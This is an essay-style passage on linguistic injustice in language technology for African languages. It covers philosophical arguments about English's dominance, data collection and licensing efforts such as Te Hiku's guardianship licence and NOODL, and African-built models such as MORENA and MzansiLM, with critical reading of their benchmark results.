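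Khanna and Li credit Helm and colleagues with applying Fricker's idea to language technology in 2024, under the name "language modelling bias". A tool has this bias if its design lets it handle the concepts of some languages precisely and those of others only roughly. For example, a multilingual dictionary built from a list of English meanings has entries for "brother" and "sister". The Yoruba word *ẹ̀gbọ́n*, which means an older sibling of either sex, fits neither. Adding thousands more Yoruba words wouldn't solve the problem, because the list of meanings would still be English.

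The comparison with Wood is only partly right, because she lacked a word, while Yoruba speakers have *ẹ̀gbọ́n* and understand one another. The harm begins when someone else has to rely on machine translation. A British social worker who reads a family's translated statement may never learn which child is the elder, and the family may be unable to tell that this detail was lost. Khanna and Li go further and treat the gap between a language's use in daily life and its presence online as a direct source of hermeneutical injustice. That inference seems hasty, since a community can be absent from the web without being misunderstood.

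*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes how speakers of poorly supported languages may receive different information from a model because its makers gave their language a low priority. This harm can occur even when no concept is missing. The leading models in the *NaijaFacts* test did worse on questions about Nigeria in Yoruba than in English, so a Nigerian who asks in Yoruba is more likely to get a wrong answer.

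Technology also changes who controls mixing. A teenager in Nairobi can invent a Sheng word and hear strangers use it within a month, but cannot add a token to a language model's vocabulary. Some web corpora also leave out pages that mix languages, which removes much of the writing that a defender of contamination would most want to keep. The people who write such rules are usually trying to remove junk and need not have meant any harm, but Sheng speakers had no chance to tell them that the rules would also remove Sheng.

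Unequal respect is harder to measure and perhaps harder to cure. Hannerz quotes W. E. B. Du Bois on the strain of "always looking at one's self through the eyes of others", and contrasts him with the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrates mongrels and mixtures. Both descriptions can fit the same person. A Kenyan may enjoy switching between three languages with friends, then worry about how a job application in English will sound to a stranger.

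Van Parijs's remedy is to let each language be "queen" in some territory, where schools, courts and public offices would use it and newcomers would have to learn it. Quebec does this for French, and its language charter even requires software on sale there to be available in French if a French version exists. The plan fits places where one language clearly predominates. In Nigeria, it could give this status to Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, leaving speakers of several hundred smaller languages to use a neighbour's language instead of English. Some of them might resent that more than using English. Chatbots also have no territory, although a government could still require those sold in its country to support its official languages.

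### Do free choice and shared benefits make it fair?

Parents in Lagos and Nairobi who pay for English-medium schools are usually making a sensible decision. But sensible decisions can add up to a result that the people who made them dislike. Van Parijs points out that the local language is not endangered when one family switches to a school in the dominant language, but it is when every family does.

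Suppose that moving a child to the English school is worth 2 points to the child's family, but weakens the local language, a loss of 0.05 points to each of the 100 families in the community. A family gains 1.95 points by moving its child, whatever the others do, so they all move, and each gains 2 points and loses 5. A rule against moving would have left them better off. If the loss from each move were only 0.01 points per family, however, every family would finish 1 point ahead, and the rule would leave them worse off. So parents' free choice is a good defence of the result only where they care little for their language, and an outsider cannot decide for them how much they care.

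Politeness has a similar effect. When people with different languages meet, they tend to speak the one that the weakest speaker among them knows best. Van Parijs sums this up as "the kinder the people, the unkinder the languages". Refusing to switch would protect the weaker language, but few people do it for long because it is rude. In *Structural Linguistic Injustice*, Song likewise argues that choices and attitudes that look harmless individually can make serious collective harm possible.

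Appiah distrusts people who claim that others have "no real choice", because they often mean that others have chosen wrongly. But he accepts that some people are too poor to live the life they want, and calls this a genuine problem. His essay describes Eddie, a childhood friend's brother, who was never very comfortable in English, the language of Ghana's government and schools, and still prefers Asante-Twi on the telephone. Eddie later learned Japanese because he had married a Japanese woman and lived in Japan. He may have had little more choice about learning Japanese than English, but he chose to move to Japan, whereas schools in Ghana already used English. Waldron's San Franciscan, who learns Spanish by choice, is in a more comfortable position than Eddie was with either language.

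A different defence is that a shared language makes everyone better off. Robichaud, summarising Van Parijs, describes benefits well beyond trade. People across the world could justify their views to one another, which could make it politically possible to redistribute wealth from the rich to the poorest. Poor countries might then gain much more than the language lessons cost.

This is a good reason to want a lingua franca, but it doesn't settle how to divide the burden. In the Valley and Ridge example, everybody gains from the shared language even when Ridge speakers bear the whole burden, but the division is still lopsided. The premise also overstates the benefits of English today, because most people do not speak it. A litigant who cannot follow their case in a Kenyan court isn't helped by the fact that lawyers in Nairobi and London can understand each other.

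### Can time make an old wrong just?

In "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), Waldron makes another argument that bears on English. Christie, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, quotes its central claim, that something unjust in one set of circumstances may have effects that become just when circumstances change. Waldron's example is a group that forces its way to another group's waterhole. At first this is theft. Then a drought dries up all the other waterholes in the region. Justice now requires the owners to share theirs, so the intruders may stay even though they were wrong to come.

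Harrison's *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* (2021) explains that Waldron applied this mainly to land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples, especially the Māori of New Zealand. Douglas Sanderson's *Against Supersession* (2011) identifies two further arguments in Waldron's work: that nobody can verify what would have happened without the injustice, and that entitlements fade with time.

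All three have some force for English in Africa. Millions of Nigerians who had no part in the conquest now depend on English, and abolishing it tomorrow would hurt them. No one can say which languages Nigeria would have used if the British had not colonized it. Ethiopia, which was never a British colony, also came to teach secondary school in English.

But Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, finds that Waldron establishes only that an unjust distribution *may* become just in limited circumstances, and Waldron himself says that this does not always happen. Changed circumstances might justify keeping English in Nigerian courts without justifying the burden it puts on people who do not speak it. After the drought, the two groups may share the waterhole, but one may not charge the other double for every bucket. A surcharge on Yoruba messages is a present arrangement,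 so the time that has passed since 1861 cannot excuse it.

In *Superseding structural linguistic injustice* (2022), Song asks when the claims of endangered language groups might lapse. Her answer depends mostly on present conditions, especially whether members of these groups can live with dignity. History still affects how strong their claims are. For example, indifference to a language may hurt its speakers more when an earlier government beat children for speaking it.

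### Levelling down, and claims on behalf of cultures

Some ways of making languages equal would help nobody. A company could make its English chatbot as bad as its Wolof one, or add useless tokens to English until English users paid as much as Wolof users. If equality is good in itself, then ruining the English chatbot would be an improvement in at least one respect, which most people find absurd. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection to equality.

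The objection is serious for anyone who wants equal ratios for their own sake, because a government could also equalise them by destroying benefits. It doesn't apply to someone who wants the people with the worst service to do better. In the example, equal pricing costs Valley speakers $3.33 a year, and the money reduces other people's bills. Developers can often improve models without making anyone worse off, as Meta did when it gave Llama 4 a longer list of tokens.

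Territorial rules are harder to justify because they limit parents' choices. If a government made Yoruba the only language of secondary schools in Lagos before anyone had written the textbooks, a generation of children would get a worse education for the sake of the language's dignity. Van Parijs could reply that a well-designed rule would come with books and teachers. Until those exist, offering good schools in both Yoruba and English seems better than banning one of them.

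Complaints about unequal burdens, say and respect are compatible with Appiah's principle that individuals come first, because they can each be traced to a person, such as the learner who spent the years, the customer who pays the surcharge or the child with a metal plate round the neck. Yoruba itself has no feelings, and nobody wrongs a language by giving up speaking it. Van Parijs's argument is also about people, in his case speakers who want to keep their language and see it disappear because of choices that none of them can reverse alone. He does not assume that each language has a right to survive.

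Taking individuals seriously limits what outsiders can demand. If the last speakers of a language freely prefer another and have a decent alternative, outsiders may regret the loss as they would the burning of a library, but they cannot demand that the speakers' children keep speaking it for the sake of diversity.

### What depends on colonial history

Much of the argument does not depend on colonialism. Amharic has a higher tokenization premium than Yoruba, although Ethiopia spent only a few years under foreign rule. An Amharic speaker who pays more for the same answer has at least as good a complaint as a Yoruba speaker. Learners also spend years on English, speakers are subject to rules about text that they had no chance to discuss, and the patient's translated answers leave something out. These complaints would stand even if English had become the world's shared language by lottery, and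 they also apply to Tibetan speakers who need Mandarin.

Unequal respect for languages depends on some history, but that history need not be colonial. Flemish speakers in Belgium resented the higher standing of French, though no overseas conquest was involved. In Kenya, colonial schools punished pupils for speaking their own languages. A parent there can point to particular acts of contempt and the people who ordered them, which makes the complaint stronger and more specific.

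History matters most for deciding who owes what. If people should pay in proportion to what they gain from English, an American owes about as much as a Briton, regardless of whose ancestors governed Lagos. To show that Britain owes a special debt, one needs the historical argument, which is difficult because it depends on what would have happened without colonial rule. A Yoruba speaker could therefore ask an American company to lower its charges without mentioning the empire, but would need that history to argue that the British government should pay for Yoruba schoolbooks as compensation.

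## Building technology in African languages and controlling it

African researchers, companies and governments are trying to change the defaults of language technology themselves, mostly with money from abroad. A chatbot that works well in Wolof needs Wolof recordings and text, software that recognises the language, a suitable tokenizer and a model trained on this data. It also needs people who choose to use it in Wolof. Most projects so far have worked on recordings and text, because the rest depends on them.

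### Collecting speech and text

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in Zulu, began in 2019 as an online network of African researchers. In its best-known paper, Wilhelmina Nekoto and dozens of colleagues (2020) argued that machine translation specialists could not fix the shortage of data on their own. Translators, writers, programmers and evaluators, many without research training, therefore worked together. They produced tests as well as the translation systems built partly from JW300, and speakers judged the output in about a third of the languages.

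Masakhane had over 3,000 members on the messaging service Slack by 2025, according to *The African Languages Lab* (Issaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Masakhane has probably done more for research skills and testing than for the amount of data. Its collections of news articles and labelled sentences are now commonly used to test African language models.

The largest recent collections are of speech, which suits people who rarely write their own language. African Next Voices recorded about 9,000 hours in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, much of it about farming, health and education. The Gates Foundation gave $2.2 million, or roughly $240 per recorded hour. Google released another collection, WAXAL (Wolof for "speak"), in early 2026. Makerere University, the University of Ghana and other African partners made its recordings and kept ownership of them.

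The newest programme, LINGUA Africa, chose its projects in August 2026. *Africa's AI Push Targets Languages Spoken by 500 Million People* (Bwire, 2026) lists some of them. Makerere will record speech about maternal and child health in Luganda, Acholi, Dholuo, Dinka and Juba Arabic, and the Kenyan organisation Ushahidi will work on Tonga, Tjwao and Doma.

| Project | Material | Main funders | Terms |
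|---|---|---|---|
| African Next Voices | About 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages | Gates Foundation | Open access |
| WAXAL | About 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in 21 languages, plus studio recordings | Google | Permissive licences |
| LINGUA Africa | 26 projects in more than 50 languages, only just begun | Microsoft, Gates Foundation, Google.org | Open data, models and applications |

The 500 million people in Bwire's title speak the languages that LINGUA Africa covers, but nobody yet knows how many of them will use anything the projects build.

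A large speech dataset can also cover its languages very unevenly. The African Languages Lab, a university-based group, assembled 12,628 hours of speech in 40 languages, partly from existing collections. Kinyarwanda, Arabic, Luganda and Swahili account for about three-quarters of those hours, and many of the other languages have under 100 hours each.

Better language detection would also help keep more African text in web corpora. The French company Pleias and GSMA, an association of mobile phone operators, released a detector called CommonLingua that covers 61 African languages. GSMA reports that CommonLingua labelled 83 per cent of texts correctly on the CommonLID test, over ten percentage points more than leading alternatives.

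### MORENA and other models trained from scratch

MORENA is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that the South African start-up Vambo AI trained from scratch on English, French and 12 African languages, including Shona, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026) puts the computing cost at about $40,000. Anyone can download the model.

Vambo's main evidence for its quality is a score of 1.408 bits per byte on African text, the best of 26 models. The measure works as follows:

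bits per byte = sum of −log₂(probability the model gave each actual token) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Dividing a model's total bits by bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits a 40-byte sentence into 10 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/64, which corresponds to 6 bits. The total is 60 bits, or 1.5 per byte. Another model splits the same sentence into 20 tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16, which corresponds to 4 bits. Its total is 80 bits, or 2 per byte, so it does worse on the sentence even though it uses fewer bits per token.

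By this measure MORENA beat a Google model eight times its size. It also beat Lugha-Llama, an adapted version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in 8 of the 12 languages. Udinmwen's (2026) headline, *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals*, is fair only for predicting text. A model can predict the words in a Yoruba sentence well and still be unable to answer a question about it. Vambo recommends further training for particular tasks, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026).

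MzansiLM, from the University of Cape Town, is much smaller still, with 125 million parameters. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues trained it from scratch on South Africa's eleven official written languages (*MzansiText and MzansiLM*, 2026). Training took 27 hours on four chips, which would cost about $200 at the rate Vambo seems to have paid. The table compares its performance in Xhosa with that of two larger multilingual models. Higher scores mean a closer match with what a person wrote.

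| Model | Parameters | Turning facts into sentences | Writing news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM, trained further for each task | 0.125 billion | 31.6 | 5.7 |
| Google's mT5-base | 0.58 billion | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| Cohere's Aya | 13 billion | 22.1 | 15.2 |

A tiny model can evidently do one narrow job well. But the version of MzansiLM trained on many tasks at once scored zero on turning facts into sentences, and the model's results on reasoning tests were close to chance.

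MzansiLM's training text is also 84 per cent English and Afrikaans, although fewer than one South African in five speaks either as a first language. Ndebele has more than a million native speakers but makes up only 0.02 per cent of the text. Lombard and colleagues tried limiting English and Afrikaans to a quarter of the text each, but the model got worse, presumably because it then had much less text to learn from.

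Some of the highest scores in this field come from very small tests. Kambale and Sankara (2026), in *Pearl-Chat*, built a Luganda model with only 8.5 million parameters and reported that its answers to six test questions almost perfectly matched the expected ones. Even a perfect score would not rule out a high failure rate, because a model that fails on nearly four questions in ten would still get all six right about one time in twenty. Pearl-Chat also gave each next token in its six validation dialogues a typical probability of 83 per cent. Real conversation is less predictable than that, so those dialogues were probably very similar to the training ones. Kambale and Sankara removed duplicates, but their method catches only exact copies.

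### Adapting large foreign models

Google and Meta have added African languages in much larger batches. In June 2024, Google Translate added 110 languages, about a quarter of them African, including Wolof. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* covers 55 African languages. These systems reach far more people than MORENA or MzansiLM, but Meta licenses its model only for non-commercial use, so start-ups cannot sell products built on it.

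African researchers can also continue training a general foreign model on African text. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 languages in *AfriqueLLM*, using models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. The table shows average scores in African languages for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

| Model | Translation | School mathematics | General knowledge | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
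|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 before adaptation | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Adapted mainly with African text | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| Adapted with code, mathematics and translated English as well | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 3 with Google's own post-training | 47.8 | 36.5 | 46.8 | 40.2 |
| Meta's largest translation model | 65.7 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Adaptation made a general model as good as Meta's specialised one at translation, but it helped much less with knowledge and mathematics. Google's ordinary post-training improved mathematics more than any of the adaptations did, so combining post-training with adaptation might work better. The scores in the last column look weak throughout because guessing among the three possible answers would score 33.

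Researchers should compare models trained from scratch with adapted ones on the same practical tasks. MORENA and Lugha-Llama have been compared only on text prediction, where MORENA mostly did better. In an older comparison, Lombard and colleagues report that InkubaLM, a model with 400 million parameters that the South African company Lelapa AI introduced in 2024, matched or beat the much larger Llama 3 on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. But many models score close to chance on those tests, so the results are weak evidence of what either model can do.

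Adapting a strong foreign model currently seems better for a service that has to answer varied questions. Training from scratch makes more sense for a narrow task or a cheap device, and it lets developers control the tokenizer, which determines how many tokens a text takes. Gemma 3 needs 39 per cent more tokens than MORENA for the same African-language text.

Both approaches still use English. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate English web pages and mathematics problems into 17 African languages for their training text. Princeton University's *Lugha-Llama* reports that adding English educational text raised scores on African-language knowledge tests. English text can therefore improve a Hausa model, but some of what the model learns to say in Hausa will come from American writing about food, politics or health.

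### Te Hiku Media and the guardianship licence

The best-known refusal to share speech data comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, and it collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build a speech recogniser for Māori and later reported an accuracy of 92 per cent.

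Companies also wanted the recordings. Te Hiku refused to hand them over or to publish them under an ordinary open licence. Its leaders did not want a foreign company to sell Māori back to families whose grandparents had been beaten at school for speaking it.

Te Hiku wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under it, Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people who gave them and does not claim to own them. Anyone who wants to use the recordings has to ask, and Te Hiku expects the use to benefit Māori. The licence rules out uses such as surveillance.

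The licence protected those recordings, but it could not stop other companies from training models on Māori. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff called this another case of colonisation and asked what right OpenAI had to the audio and who would profit. In April 2026, a Māori text model built on Gemma also appeared. Featherless AI's *byol mri 1b cpt* (2026) attributes it to a group called AI for Good Lab. Nothing suggests that it used Te Hiku's recordings, which a text model would hardly need.

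### Licences that charge some users

Two African licences are meant to offer a middle ground between releasing data openly and refusing to share it. One is part of the Esethu framework, which Jenalea Rajab and colleagues proposed in 2025 and tried on a small set of Xhosa recordings. African organisations may use the data freely, while companies elsewhere have to pay. The income is meant to fund more recordings, so that a community does not need a new grant each time.

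Lawyers and researchers at the University of Pretoria and Strathmore University in Nairobi created the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, or NOODL. "Nwulite Obodo" is Igbo for raising up the community. The licence gives users in developing countries terms much like those of an ordinary open licence, but requires users in rich countries to agree to give something back, such as money, equipment or training.

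Supporters of open release can point to work that permission rules might have prevented. Lombard and colleagues built and tested MzansiLM with public collections, several of them from Masakhane. CommonLingua's training data included WAXAL text, according to Tech Labari's *Pleias and the GSMA Release Open Source Language Platform*. Pleias, a foreign company, took African data without paying for it but gave everyone a useful tool in return. Requiring a committee's approval for a licence may also delay a student in Ibadan by a term, when an open dataset could be downloaded immediately.

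Supporters of restriction answer that equal permission does not produce equal benefits. A company with thousands of chips and a billion users can turn 1,000 hours of Hausa speech into a product within weeks. A Nigerian start-up may then have to compete with a free version of the service it planned to sell. Open data helps the start-up build its first version, but it also helps the larger company build a product that could put the start-up out of business.

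The tiered licences answer this objection better than full openness or refusal, but they are hard to enforce. Outsiders can rarely tell what data went into a model. Lawyers would also have to decide whether a Lagos start-up with American owners counts as African. And a small community's data may be worth too little for a large company to negotiate over, in which case the licence earns nothing and the company leaves the language out.

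Who may sign a licence on a community's behalf matters as much as the licence's wording. Te Hiku is a broadcaster with long-standing ties to the families who made the recordings. No organisation has a comparable claim to speak for 46 million Yoruba speakers, some of whom would willingly share all the data with Google. Restrictive licences therefore suit recordings from an identifiable group, especially stories or ritual speech that not everyone is entitled to hear. Informed consent and an open licence are probably enough for recordings of people reading out everyday sentences, such as ones about the weather.

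The African Languages Lab lets contributors withdraw consent at any time, but nobody can delete every copy that others have made of a recording, or remove the recording cleanly from a trained model.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation and 59 other signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Masakhane and Lelapa AI, set a five-year goal of enabling 3.4 billion people to use AI in languages it now serves badly. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) promises open licences and respect for "data sovereignty", a community's right to decide what happens to its data. The signatories have not yet explained which takes priority when a community objects to its data being openly licensed.

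### Do people use the tools, and in which language?

There is far more evidence about what developers have built than about what people want. One encouraging case is Farmer.Chat, which serves small-scale farmers in India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria in several local languages. By 2024 more than 15,000 farmers had asked it over 300,000 questions, about 20 each. These farmers clearly wanted advice, but the totals do not show how many would have asked in English if that had been the only choice.

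Kenyans and Nigerians read Wikipedia overwhelmingly in English, even though it has editions in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo. They may prefer English, but the English edition also has far more articles, so a Kenyan who looks up diabetes in English may simply want the longer article. Many people also learned to read mainly in English and find it easier to read, whatever they speak at home.

Surveys generally find that people prefer their own language. In 2020, CSA Research surveyed 8,709 consumers in 29 countries, and 65 per cent preferred content in their own language even if its quality was poor. CSA Research advises the translation industry, so it has some stake in this result. The result may not hold in Lagos, because many respondents lived in countries such as Japan, where people also go to school in their own language.

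The language people want to use probably depends on the task. Someone in Kisumu might describe a child's symptoms in Luo, write a job application in English and joke with friends in a mixture. A useful survey would ask about each task separately. Better still, a company could offer the same service at the same quality in Luo, Swahili and English, and count how many people choose each.

Arab News' *Africa's mother tongues are finding new life* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a growing number of young Africans, at home and abroad, who are learning their families' languages, though it gives no figures for the continent. The Lagos game show *Masoyinbo* ("Do not speak English") tests contestants in Yoruba, and the website ZimbOriginal teaches African languages. The learners are not necessarily giving up English, and some are learning these languages precisely because they grew up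 with English instead.

### How far the default has changed

These efforts have added languages. Google Translate did not offer Wolof in 2021, and now it does. But adding a language does not change the default if speakers still have to look for it, or if the answers are so much worse that French remains the sensible choice. Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, Elizabeth Kelly, admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular", according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026).

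The base models are still mostly foreign, even in national projects. In 2025 Nigeria's government released N-ATLaS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian English built on Meta's Llama. In July 2026 Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo joined GSMA in a programme to extend Nigeria's approach (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Sunbird now has a 69-language version of Sunflower based on Gemma. MORENA and MzansiLM matter mainly because their base models were made in Africa, but neither can yet replace a leading chatbot.

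Funding is even more concentrated. The Seattle-based Gates Foundation supports African Next Voices, LINGUA Africa and the new coalition, so a change in its priorities could hurt all three. Vambo has received about $300,000 in grants, including $20,000 from Meta, according to AI World. Even when these funders do not interfere, they decide which problems get money, and health and farming get more than novels or court records.

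Hosting is easier to change, because small models do not need a foreign data centre. Crane AI Labs in Uganda adapted a one-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer in Swahili without an internet connection, according to Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*. Amini (2026), an African company, released a model that runs on a single chip and turns paper records into data, so a government can keep its land registers in its own building. The company reports that its model had lower error rates across ten African languages than four other open models. Such tools might eventually digitise a good deal of unread African-language text, although many official archives are in English and would add to the supply of English text instead.

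So far, African developers have gained more control over data, testing and adaptation than over base models or funding. The default language has changed mainly in single-purpose services designed for one group of speakers. A health ministry could extend this change without waiting for a better general model. For example, a clinic's phone line in Kano could greet callers in Hausa and offer English as the second option.
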